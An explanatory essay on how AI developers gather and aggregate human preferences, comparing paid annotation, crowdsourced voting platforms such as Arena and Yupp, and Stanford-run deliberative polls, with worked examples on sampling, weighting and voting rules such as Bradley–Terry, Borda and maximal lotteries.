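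Yupp announced on 31 March 2026 that it was closing. It had signed up 1.3 million users and had several AI developers as paying customers. According to Telecomlive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why*, Yupp's founder, Pankaj Gupta, said in a post that the company had not found a strong enough market for its product. In a longer statement quoted by the website Infinity Compliance, Gupta blamed the rise of agents, AI systems that use tools and other software to carry out tasks. "The future is not just models but agentic systems," he wrote, and he thought this made it hard for a business like Yupp's to survive. He returned the remaining money to investors.

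Nico adds two explanations. Developers had come to prefer specialists' judgements to those of ordinary users, which fits the rise of companies like Mercor. Users may also have grown tired of comparing answers, since most people eventually want one system that works. Yupp had even added a feature called "Help Me Choose".

Agents can't be the whole explanation, because Arena's revenue more than tripled in the same half-year. Arena had a well-known ranking before Yupp existed, and it didn't have to pay for votes. In November 2025, it had also launched a test of models that build software in several steps. With only two companies to compare, it is hard to say which of these advantages mattered most.

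Other schemes use points to share credit fairly. Crowd-SFT, proposed by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, invites the public to help with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. The researchers designed its points to track each contributor's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much one member adds to a joint result.

To see how a Shapley value works, suppose Ana's examples alone would improve a model by 6 points, Ben's alone would improve it by 4, and both together would improve it by 8, because they overlap. If Ana comes first, she adds 6 and Ben adds 2. If Ben comes first, he adds 4 and Ana adds 4. Averaging over the two orders gives Ana 5 and Ben 3, which adds up to the full 8. An exact calculation needs the result for every possible combination of contributors. Two people form only three combinations, but 20 people form more than a million, too many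 to train a model on each, so a points system has to approximate the values with much less computation.

This is fair in the sense that it rewards Ana for moving the model towards a goal that someone has already set. If the goal is a chatbot that stays neutral on abortion, a contributor who writes good answers that take a side will earn little, no matter how many people agree with her.

### The case for a public pool of feedback

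Most feedback on chatbots comes from ordinary use, and the companies that run the chatbots keep it. In *The future of open human feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2025) want a public alternative. They look for lessons in open-source software and citizen science, where volunteers have built things that anyone can use. If feedback were public, universities and small companies could train models on real human judgements, and outsiders could study the judgements.

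An open pool of feedback is a public good, so individuals have little reason to contribute. One person's ratings will barely change a model that millions use, and she gets the improved model whether or not she contributes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues propose to build the pool from feedback loops between specialised models and the people who use them. Welsh speakers, for example, might correct a model that writes poor Welsh. They would soon have a better model, and their corrections would also go into the general pool. Each correction matters more in a small community, so people have a much stronger reason to contribute. This approach works less well for a question such as how chatbots should handle abortion, where no small group gets most of the benefit.

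Privacy is harder to solve, because the most useful conversations are real ones, which contain names, illnesses and other people's secrets. OpenAssistant told its volunteers that they were writing for a public dataset, which protected them but presumably also affected what they wrote. Crowdfunded feedback also needs money for computers and moderators. OpenAssistant depended on donations from companies, which can stop donating.

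Arena has released some of its data publicly and warns visitors that it may publish their prompts and votes. It also shares some data with model providers so that they can improve their models. People who vote on Arena therefore help to train commercial products as well as rank them, which they may not have intended.

### What contributors decide for themselves

Crowdfunded feedback appeals to developers because it comes in enormous quantities from people with real questions. Each extra vote costs the platform little more than running two models. Arena's visitors also know what they wanted from an answer because they asked the question, while paid annotators judge answers to somebody else's question, even when they work from real prompts, as NVIDIA's did.

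The drawback is that contributors decide what to ask, so the developer can't order data on a particular topic. Suppose one Arena prompt in a thousand is about abortion, and in a tenth of those battles one answer takes a side while the other only lays out the arguments. A million votes would then contain 100 useful comparisons. If 60 of them favoured the neutral answer, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the result would barely show that a majority prefers it. A company that pays annotators could order 10,000 such pairs.

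The mix of questions also affects the ranking. If 30% of prompts are about coding, a model that wins 70% of battles about coding and 45% of all the others wins 52.5% overall and looks better than its average opponent. If the share of coding prompts falls to 10%, it wins only 47.5% and looks worse, even though neither the model nor anyone's opinion of it has changed. Separate rankings for each type of question solve this for a reader who wants a coding model, but a single overall score always depends on what visitors ask.

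Contributors also decide how often to come back. Suppose that out of 100 users, 60 prefer answers that lay out the arguments on abortion and 40 prefer answers that take a side. If each person in the first group votes three times and each person in the second votes once, the platform records 180 votes to 40, turning a 60% majority of users into an 82% majority of votes. This could easily happen if most of the models avoid taking sides, because people who dislike that would have less reason to return.

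A platform can correct for this by counting each person once, if it can recognise returning users. It can also report results for different groups separately. According to The Next Web, Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, a rival to Arena, aims to separate results by language, region and profession. Neither correction captures the opinions of people who never visited the site.

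## How does a deliberative poll on AI work?

The organisers of a deliberative poll choose whom to ask, so they may well invite people who have never used a chatbot and wouldn't vote on Arena. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) reports that James Fishkin ran the first one in the United Kingdom in 1994. He now directs the Stanford lab behind a series of polls on AI.

In a deliberative poll, participants get time to study and discuss an issue, and then each fills in a questionnaire. An ordinary poll records whatever people happen to think when asked. Members of a citizens' assembly also study and discuss an issue first, but they then write recommendations together. Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to agree, so the result shows how far they are still divided as well as what most of them think.

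### The reason for each step

Suppose a company wants to know whether the public thinks chatbots should give their own opinion on contested political issues. It first needs a sample that resembles the whole public, because the aim is to estimate what everyone would think if they had time to study the question. To get one, organisers have to invite many more people than will take part. Chang and colleagues report that the polling company YouGov interviewed 4,082 Americans for Meta's October 2023 forum on chatbots. Of these, 1,357 expressed interest, and the organisers put 968 in the group they would invite and 389 in the control group. In the end, 393 Americans took part.

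YouGov draws its samples from people who have signed up to answer surveys, so this was not strictly a random sample of the public. To compensate, YouGov weighted the answers, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matched the population on chosen characteristics. For the American sample, these were gender, age, education and race. Weighting can't correct for characteristics that nobody measured, such as willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

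Participants take the first survey before they discuss anything. Researchers need these answers to tell whether the event changed participants' minds. The answers also show whether the people who attended already differed from the control group.

Participants then receive a briefing with background on each proposal and arguments for and against it. If the proposal is that chatbots should state political opinions, an argument for it might be that users can more easily discount a chatbot's bias when its opinions are open, and an argument against it that one chatbot with millions of users could sway an election. An advisory committee checks the material, because participants who read only one side would mostly repeat what the organisers had told them. Facts can matter as much as arguments. When 523 Americans met in Dallas in 2019 to discuss national policy, Democrats' support for a government-funded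 bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21%, which Bzdek attributes to a better understanding of the cost.

The company pays for participants to meet in small groups because people who read alone can skip the arguments they dislike. In a group, they have to listen to people who believe those arguments and give reasons for their own views. The participants in Meta's forum met by video in 166 groups of about ten, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*.

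Software moderated these groups. Stanford's online platform manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who haven't spoken, steps in when someone is uncivil and moves the group on to the next proposal. Every group therefore gets the same moderation, and no moderator can reveal an opinion. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* points out that much larger events become realistic if the software moderates well. In 2004, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a "Deliberation Day", when the whole country would meet in small groups before an election, but organising that face to face would probably require legislation.

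Near the end of each discussion, the group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. One group might ask whether a chatbot that stays neutral on abortion would also have to stay neutral on vaccines. The experts have to address the participants' questions, and they can challenge one another's misleading answers.

Participants finish by answering the original questions again. The wording stays the same, so it can't explain any change in their answers. The control group also answers both surveys but gets no briefing and joins no discussion.

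### What participants concluded about chatbots

Meta's forum took place on 28 and 29 October 2023. Chang and colleagues treat it as four polls because Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States each had its own sample and language. The biggest changes on the proposals in any country were about 16 percentage points. The table shows some of the largest changes.

| Position | Country | Before | After |
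|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should be human-like | Spain | 38% | 54% |
| Chatbots should not use past conversations without telling the user | United States | 36% | 52% |
| A chatbot with an entertaining personality should not answer questions outside that role | United States | 43% | 58% |
| A chatbot should say that it is a bot in every answer | United States | 34% | 19% |
| Informed users should be able to use chatbots as they like, including for romance | Germany | 26% | 37% |

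Americans' views on disclosure changed between the two surveys. Before the weekend event, their most popular option was a reminder in every answer. Afterwards, it came well behind a single notice when the user registers (39%) and a reminder every few questions (37%). A developer that acted on the first survey instead of waiting for the second would have built the most intrusive of the three versions.

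Opposition to the secret use of past conversations rose by 11 to 16 points in all four countries. But after the event, at least 78% of participants in each country supported using past conversations if the user knew about it and could delete the record. More than 70% in every country wanted developers to train chatbots to offer only friendly companionship, not romance.

Some of the changes came from people who had started without an opinion. In Germany, support for letting informed users do as they like rose by 11.5 points, while opposition stayed at about 50%. The share who answered "don't know" fell by 8.7 points, and the share in the middle fell by 3.2. In the United States, the fall in "don't know" answers on the question about entertaining chatbots was about two-thirds the size of the rise in support. These are totals, so individuals may have moved in both directions, but on balance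 few opponents seem to have changed sides on either question.

Participants also knew more by the end. The share of Germans who could say what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" (to produce false or nonsensical output) rose from 40% to 60%, and the American share from 34% to 50%. But only 24% of the Americans knew what kind of data developers use to train language models. Some of the learning probably came from practice, because the share of Americans who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60% to 71% between the surveys.

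Several proposals on political topics began "AI chatbots should provide the tradeoffs on a topic" and then offered different sources for the perspectives. Participants could choose whose arguments a chatbot should present on abortion, for instance, but they couldn't use these proposals to say that it should take a side. By the end, 62% of Americans and 70% of Germans wanted chatbots to use perspectives from the user's national organisations, unless these were inconsistent with fundamental human rights or marginalised some groups. Without that exception, support was 39% among Americans and 30% among Germans. The exception gives developers little help with abortion, since people on both sides appeal to fundamental rights.

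### Subtracting the control group

The changes in the table include any that would have happened without the forum. For example, the first survey alone may have made people think about the issues. The researchers remove such effects by subtracting the change in the control group from the change among participants.

The secret use of past conversations works as an example. Chang and colleagues had both groups rate the proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The American participants' average fell from 5.11 to 4.15, and the American controls' from 5.14 to 4.77. So

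effect of the forum = (4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.96 + 0.37 = −0.59

The control group, which did not take part, changed more than a third as much as the participants did. The remaining difference of 0.59 is still the largest effect in the American results and is unlikely to be due to chance. In Brazil, where the control group hardly changed, the effect was almost twice as large, at −1.15.

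Subtracting the control group's change can remove most of an apparent effect. German participants' average rating of chatbots that seem as human as possible without the user's knowledge fell by 0.69, which on its own passes the strictest test of statistical significance in the report. But the German control group's rating fell by 0.50, and the remaining difference of 0.19 could easily be due to chance. Without a control group, the fall would have looked like one of the clearest results of the deliberation.

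A change in the control group can also make the estimated effect larger. The largest effect in Germany, 1.01 points, was on whether chatbots should take their information mainly from organisations in the user's own country. Participants' support rose by about 0.48, while controls' support fell by 0.53, so more than half of the estimated effect comes from people who did not attend. The estimate is right if participants' support would also have fallen had they not attended, but nobody can check this.

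The German participants and controls were also imperfectly matched. Before the event, they differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals, when chance alone would produce about two such differences. On national organisations as a source, participants started 0.7 points below the controls and ended about 0.3 points above them. Some of the initial gap may have been due to chance in how people answered the first survey, and that part would have shrunk by the second survey regardless of the forum. But this shrinkage would not normally move participants past the controls, so the forum probably had an effect, but one smaller than 1.01 points.

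With so many proposals, some results will look significant by chance. Chang and colleagues compared 36 proposals in each of four countries and found 30 significant effects in the 144 comparisons. If the forum had changed nobody's mind, they should still have found about seven. The evidence that deliberation changed opinions is therefore strong overall, but it is weaker for the United States alone, which had four significant effects where chance would give about two.

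Comparing participants with controls gives the effect of the whole event. It can't show whether people changed their minds because of the briefing, the other participants or the experts, or because they tried ChatGPT and liked it. The published comparison also covers only the proposals. The share of participants who thought AI has a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points in each country, but without the controls' answers to that question, readers can't tell how much of the rise the forum caused.

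### Agents, wearables and public services

In October 2024, Meta held another forum, this time on AI agents, with people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses Fishkin's lab, reports around 900 participants and about 1,000 controls. Participants considered 19 proposals on how agents should deal with users and how much they should personalise their behaviour. They wanted users to actively choose what an agent remembers rather than accept a default. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks out of the user's sight.

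According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones. They also favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues. As in the first forum, many people tried AI between the surveys. In Turkey, the share who had used it rose from nearly 70% to 84%.

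On one question, opinion moved in opposite directions in the two forums. Agreement that AI will make people less lonely fell in the 2024 forum, whereas support for a similar statement about chatbots had risen in 2023, by more than 10 points in Spain. The reason is unclear because the countries, the year and the technology all differed. But a developer would be unwise to use a result from Spain to predict considered opinion in Nigeria.

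Other companies have since joined in. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 event where 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. The event involved Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing. Participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these uses if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it.

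They also wanted agents to fit local norms. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants preferred an agent that asks users about their norms to one that infers those norms from location or language data. A developer could follow that preference quite directly. The lab plans a second industry-wide forum in 2026, with more companies.

In the same month, Meta and the lab held separate forums on AI wearables, such as smart glasses with a built-in assistant. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026) reports samples of 300 people in the United States and 250 in India. The final American report, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), lists 319 participants, and the lab's report on India lists 261, who deliberated in Hindi. The guiding questions were how expectations of privacy change as wearables spread and who should decide the rules.

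People in both countries strongly supported giving users control over what data a device collects and how the company uses it. They differed over how much oversight they wanted from government and other institutions, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*. A representative sample is particularly valuable here because smart glasses also record people who don't own them, and Meta would miss those people's views if it relied on ratings from its customers.

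Governments use AI on people who have not chosen it. Sveinung Arnesen and four colleagues, including Fishkin, ran a deliberative poll on three such uses: deciding where to resettle refugees, running a welfare-to-work programme and granting parole. According to the abstract in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, participants became more supportive overall once they knew more about the cases. The researchers used a control group, so this is better evidence that information changes opinions than a survey showing that well-informed people like AI. But the results for these three uses may not apply to others.

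### A national poll on a state law

At the National Deliberation on AI Policies in October 2025, members of the public considered questions about Colorado's AI act. The topics included AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that develop or use AI systems. Congress had passed little on AI at the time, while most states had introduced their own bills. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compared the 202 national participants and the 52 from Colorado with control groups of 273 and 67 people, respectively.

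If a landlord refused a woman a flat because software had given her a low score, the act as passed in 2024 would have required an explanation of the main reason, how much the system contributed to the decision, and what kind of data it used and from where. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, also lists a chance to correct inaccurate personal data and, where technically feasible, to appeal to a human reviewer. A company that discovered its system was discriminating would have had to tell the state's attorney general.

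In an ordinary poll, most people would probably support a right of appeal for rental applicants, because it sounds fair and the question mentions no cost. A briefing could explain that someone has to review each appeal, that landlords might pass the expense on to tenants, and that an applicant might lose a home because of a mistake in her records. Support from participants who have heard these arguments is more useful to a legislator than support based on instinct.

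Neither paid annotation nor feedback from unpaid users could easily replace the poll here. The act concerned software that makes or influences decisions, so annotators and users would have no pair of answers to compare. A company could pay annotators to judge whether individual refusals were fair, but it would still not know whether the public wants a right of appeal.

The lab's online summary describes the poll's design and leaves its findings to a separate final report. The design alone is enough to work out how precise the findings could be. If the participants were simple random samples, the usual 95% margin of error for a percentage would be

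margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who give an answer and n is the number of people. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly. With p at 0.5, it is about 7 percentage points for the 202 national participants and about 14 for the 52 from Colorado. If half of the Colorado group supported a right of appeal, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 36% to 64%. To show that considered opinion in Colorado differs from considered opinion nationally, the lab would need a gap of about 15 points.

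The real margins are probably wider, because people in the same small group hear the same arguments, which tends to make their opinions slightly more alike. With groups of ten and a correlation of just 0.05 between members' final answers, 202 people provide about as much information as 139 independent ones, which widens the national margin from about 7 points to about 8.

Measuring the effect of deliberation is harder still. Suppose 20% of the national participants switch from opposing a proposal to supporting it and 10% switch the other way, a net gain of 10 points. Among the controls, 12% switch to supporting it and 10% to opposing it, a net gain of 2. The estimated effect is 8 points, but its margin of error is about 9, so the true effect could be zero. For the same changes in the Colorado samples, the margin would be about 18. The national poll could therefore detect only fairly large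 effects, and the Colorado poll only very large ones.

Colorado replaced the act weeks before it was due to take effect, so the version participants had studied never came into force. The new law is narrower and focuses on transparency and disclosure, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Legislators in other states can still learn from the participants' answers if they treat them as opinions about general principles, such as a right to human review, and remember that few participants lived in any one state.

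### Uses and limits

A deliberative poll suits a developer or legislator choosing between policies. Participants have at least seen the main arguments, and a control group gives some idea of how much difference this made. Participants also state their reasons aloud, so researchers can look for these in the discussions. If 60% of participants opposed letting chatbots give political opinions, some might fear manipulation while others might think the models too poorly informed. A better-informed chatbot could satisfy the second group but might worry the first even more. Chang and colleagues planned later reports on the arguments that participants used.

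A deliberative poll covers very few questions. The 1,545 participants in the 2023 forum gave more than 55,000 ratings in total, but they rated only 36 proposals. More proposals would leave less time to discuss each one, so the organisers have to decide in advance which questions matter most.

Deliberative polling is also slow. Chang and colleagues published their results in April 2024, six months after the event. By October 2024, Meta was consulting people about agents that act for the user, which raised questions the first group had not discussed. The wearables results took about seven months. An annotation vendor could have collected hundreds of thousands of comparisons in that time. Delay matters less for a question that will outlast the current models, such as whether a company should tell users what it remembers about them.

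A developer can't train a model directly on the results of a deliberative poll. After the 2023 forum, 67% of the American participants agreed that chatbots should be inoffensive by default, and 51% agreed that all chatbots should be able to give potentially offensive responses if users know this. At least 18% must have agreed with both. The two views can be consistent, since a default can have exceptions. But a developer would still have to decide whether an answer that takes a side on abortion counts as offensive, and what users must know before they get a potentially offensive response.

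## Whose views does each method count?

A 60% majority among annotators is evidence about the public only if the annotators resemble the public. Most paid annotators probably don't, and nobody outside Arena knows enough about its visitors to say whether they do. People who attend a deliberative poll resemble the public most closely, but they are unusual because they agreed to spend a weekend discussing AI.

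### Annotators

AI companies published the most about their annotators in 2022. Chalkidis reports that the crowd workers in Anthropic's study that year all lived in the United States and that 68% were white, which is close to the white share of the American population. They were less typical in age and education, as about 80% were 45 or younger and more than 70% had a university degree. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT were even younger, with 75% under 35, and 90% had a degree. But 53% of them came from Southeast Asia and only 17% from the United States. The two companies therefore relied on the judgements of very different people, although both wanted a helpful, honest and harmless chatbot.

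Chalkidis, whose survey runs to September 2025, found no such figures for either company's later models. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not report how many people made them or who they were. Google says it considers gender, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but does not say whether these include the comparisons that train its models.

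NVIDIA and Meta have described the annotators behind the datasets they released for other researchers, but readers can't tell from those descriptions who shaped a particular commercial chatbot. Its answers to questions about abortion could reflect the preferences of American graduates, freelancers in Southeast Asia or some other group. The growing use of doctors and lawyers as annotators has probably made annotators even less typical in education and income.

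### Users and volunteers

Arena has published many of its votes but very little about the voters. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) could group voters only by the language of their prompts, because the public data contain no other identifier. An English prompt may come from a retired teacher in Leeds or a programmer in Lagos, so nobody can tell from these data how many voters are women, are over 60 or live in India.

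The mix of voters matters, as differences between language groups show. Khalaf and colleagues picked two language groups at random, choosing large groups more often, and checked whether they preferred different models. For the five most divisive pairs of models, the groups disagreed 42% to 47% of the time. For example, people who wrote in languages other than English tended to prefer Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4 Thinking, although the Claude model was stronger overall.

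These are the extreme cases, and most pairs will have divided the groups less. The disagreement may also come more from the models than from the voters. If one model writes better Polish than its rival, Polish and English speakers can want the same thing and still vote differently.

OpenAssistant surveyed some of its volunteers, and nearly nine in ten respondents were men. Arena's visitors may be more varied, since voting takes a minute and requires no interest in building a chatbot, but that is a guess.

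### People who agree to attend

The organisers of a deliberative poll choose whom to invite, but invitees can decline. For Meta's 2023 forum, a third of the Americans YouGov interviewed expressed interest. Of those the organisers then assigned to the event, 41% took part. At those rates, 100 interviews yield about 13 participants.

Some people decline because they work at weekends, look after children or have a poor internet connection. Organisers can reduce these obstacles by paying participants or lending them equipment. It is harder to attract people who find AI boring, dislike arguing with strangers or doubt that the company will listen, and their absence is more likely to affect the result. Among the American participants, 60% had used a chatbot before the forum, which looks high for a technology that had been popular for less than a year. Others drop out partway through, and if someone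 leaves because she finds the discussion one-sided, the organisers never get her final answer.

Organisers can set a quota, a target number of participants from each group. If young men seldom accept, the organisers invite more of them until enough have agreed. The sample then matches the population on age and gender, but its answers are representative only if the young men who take part think like those who decline.

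Suppose that half of the people in every age group are interested in AI. Of these, 70% want chatbots to give their own opinion on contested political issues, compared with 40% of everyone else, so support in the whole population is 55%. If interested people are three times as likely to attend, they make up three-quarters of the participants, and support among participants is 62.5%. An age quota would not correct this, because interested people are overrepresented at every age. The organisers would need a quota for interest in AI, and there is no census figure they could use to set it.

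The survey before the event can at least reveal such a problem. In Meta's forum, the German participants already differed from the controls on about a third of the proposals before the event, perhaps partly because of differences in who turned up.

### How much the sample matters

An unrepresentative sample does little harm if everyone wants the same thing. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tested whether the choice of people changes which AI model comes out best. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 participants through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. About 300 came from the United States and 300 from the United Kingdom, in samples meant to match each country's census on age, ethnicity and gender. They spread the rest across other parts of the world so that no region would dominate. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38, but they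 all spoke English, and the group was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Participants began with a survey about themselves and how they wanted an AI system to behave. They then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about a topic that divided people where they lived. Abortion came up often, especially among Americans. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation.

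Kirk and colleagues used these scores to simulate a small group choosing one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew a group from the American sample, found the model it rated highest, and checked how other people had rated that model. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model the population liked less. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than groups of 100 drawn from the whole sample.

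Groups of 100 white participants made better choices for the population as a whole than mixed groups of the same size, but worse choices for people who weren't white. This is probably because white participants were the majority, so an all-white group reflects the majority's preferences more precisely. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would conclude that leaving out minorities had improved its product.

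No model was most people's first choice. When the most popular one in the American sample appeared alongside three others, participants chose it 45% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance.

The models' ranks also varied by region. One small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. The regional evidence is weaker, because only about 900 participants came from outside the two census-matched samples, and even random groups of 100 people produced quite different rankings. PRISM's models are also long out of date. Meta's researchers later reused its prompts in their experiment on traditional values and found that newer models give rather similar answers, so the choice between them might matter less.

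Who was asked still mattered in a larger test with newer models. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, with targets for age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Participants chatted with two unnamed models at once, out of 28 in the study, for at least three turns and then chose the better one. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

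Ranks make these differences look larger than they are, because many of the weaker models had almost the same score and a tiny change in score could move one several places. All three researchers also work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and benefits if developers decide they need people of known age and background. They have released the data, so others can check the result. If it holds, Arena's ranking depends on how old its visitors are, but its public data don't include their ages.

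Politics might matter more on other topics. Participants chose what to talk about, and 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information, most commonly about health. Democrats and Republicans may well disagree about which model answers questions about abortion better, even if they can easily agree on which one explains a diet better.

### Correcting the balance with weights

A researcher who knows that a group is lopsided can weight the answers. Suppose that a pool of 1,000 people is 70% young and 30% old, and that 65% of the young and 35% of the old prefer answer A to answer B. Support for A in the pool is

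0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 35% = 56%

If only 40% of the population is young, support for A in the population is

0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 35% = 47%

Weighting the answers reverses the majority without anyone changing their mind. The researcher counts each young person as 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, of a person, and each old person as 0.6/0.3, or two people.

The correction costs precision, because 300 old people now determine 60% of the result. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise answer:

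effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (700 × 0.57² + 300 × 2²), or about 700. This raises the margin of error from 3.1 percentage points to 3.7, so A's true support could still be slightly above half.

Weighting can't help if a group is missing, since there are no answers to weight. PRISM has no participants who speak only Spanish or Portuguese, so giving its Latin American participants more weight would only give more influence to Latin Americans who speak English.

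Weighting can make an estimate worse if a group has only a few members in the pool and they are not typical of that group. Suppose that people over 65 are 20% of the population but only 2% of the pool. Among all people over 65, 30% prefer answer A, compared with 50% of everyone else, so the true figure is 46%. But the few older people in the pool are technology enthusiasts, and 70% of them prefer A. The unweighted figure is about 50%. Weighting counts each older person in the pool about ten times and raises the figure to 54%, which nearly doubles the error.

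Adding more characteristics is bound to make some combinations of them rare. The age, ethnic and political groups that Petrova and colleagues used in the two countries can be combined in 96 ways. The researchers therefore estimated separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, and added them together before weighting the results to match the census. This needs much less data, but it misses any preference that is particular to, say, young conservatives rather than to young people or conservatives in general. The researchers did not adjust for gender or education.

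### From many rankings to one winner

Even with a perfectly representative group, a developer has to turn its members' disagreements into a decision. Suppose a chatbot could give three answers to a question about abortion. Answer A lays out the arguments, B takes a side, and C takes the same side but is badly written. The 60% of people who want a neutral chatbot rank them A, B, C. The other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

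| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lays out the arguments) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (takes a side) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (takes the same side, badly) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of its rivals by 60 to 40. But if annotators compare every pair equally often and the developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results, B gets the highest score. The fitted scores imply that B would beat A about 58% of the time, although B loses to A 60% of the time.

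The formula fails here because it places all three answers on a single scale. A beats B and C by the same margin, so B and C should have equal scores, but everybody prefers B to C. No set of scores can match all three results. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with enough comparisons and a separate score for each answer, the formula ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. This amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count.

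In this example, the Borda count picks B, which is arguably the better compromise because 40% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Critics reply that the rule favours bland answers that nobody minds over distinctive ones that many people love.

More seriously, B leads only because C is on the list. If the developer drops C, A wins by 60 to 40. Adding a bad answer therefore changes the winner without changing anyone's opinion. This can easily happen with chatbots, because a model often writes the same answer several times in slightly different words. Since most models avoid taking sides, the duplicates will usually help the neutral answer, which could then win even if only 40% of people preferred it.

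Real reward models can do worse than the Borda count. They score every answer with a single set of parameters, so improving one answer's score can make another's less accurate. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, for a simple type of reward model, this can make the model rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less.

A deliberative poll avoids much of this because the researchers publish how many people gave each answer instead of a single winner. After Meta's forum, for example, the most popular option among the Americans was for a chatbot to disclose that it is a bot once, at registration. But if each participant picked one option, as the published figures suggest, 56% wanted the chatbot to disclose it more than once.

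Publishing the figures lets outsiders see whom the developer's choice will disappoint, though it doesn't settle which version to build. The figures are less precise for small groups. A minority that makes up 10% of the population would have had about 39 members among the 393 American participants, which gives a margin of error of about 16 points.

### Other ways to count

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions, offers several alternatives to ranking answers by their average win rate. To handle near-duplicate answers, Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley–Terry fit that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. The developer then has to define "close", and similar wording may be a poor guide, because two answers about abortion might share nearly every word and still reach opposite conclusions.

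A developer can also choose the answer that beats every other one in a direct comparison. In the abortion example, that is A. Many developers move towards this rule, perhaps without meaning to, when they replace the split in votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. But sometimes no answer beats all the others, because the majorities form a cycle.

A maximal lottery deals with cycles by choosing among the answers at random. It sets the probabilities so that no rival would win more than half of its comparisons against the answers drawn. If one answer beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. In the abortion example, everyone would get answer A, including the 40% who want the chatbot to take a side.

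A lottery's result can also depend heavily on who votes, as an example from Khalaf and colleagues shows. Both English and Spanish speakers prefer Model 1 to Model 2, and Model 2 to Model 3, 80% of the time. English speakers also prefer Model 1 to Model 3 by 80 to 20, but Spanish speakers prefer Model 3 to Model 1 by the same margin. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, the lottery always picks Model 1. If they cast 49%, it picks Model 1 and Model 3 about half the time each.

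Khalaf and colleagues propose a "robust" lottery, which uses the mixture of models that does best in whichever group likes it least. In this example, it would pick Model 1 two-thirds of the time and Model 2 one-third. That mixture wins at least 40% of comparisons with any single model in either language, whereas Model 1 alone would win only 20% against Model 3 among Spanish speakers. On Arena's real votes, the ordinary lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one picked among four models. The robust lottery had a higher win rate in the worst-served language groups and a modestly lower one in the best-served groups.

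A robust lottery can protect only the groups that the data identify. If the deepest disagreement on Arena is between younger and older people, a method that uses only the language of each prompt may do nothing about it. Random choice is also an odd way to run a chatbot, because two people could ask the same question about abortion and, purely by chance, one could get a neutral answer and the other a partisan one.

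A developer can also train several reward models on the preferences of different groups, or adapt the chatbot to each user, rather than look for one winner. The chatbot could then give both sides of the abortion debate to users who want them and a firm opinion to users who prefer one. Halpern and colleagues warn that this may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. This approach also can't settle a rule that has to be the same for everyone, such as whether smart glasses must show a light when they record.

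Developers could learn more from each person, too. If 100 people each compare two answers once and split evenly, perhaps nobody cares much, or perhaps two camps feel strongly. Halpern and colleagues report that even two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these cases apart, under certain assumptions about how people choose. PRISM's sliders measure strength of feeling more directly, but two people who feel equally strongly may give different scores, such as 70 and 50.

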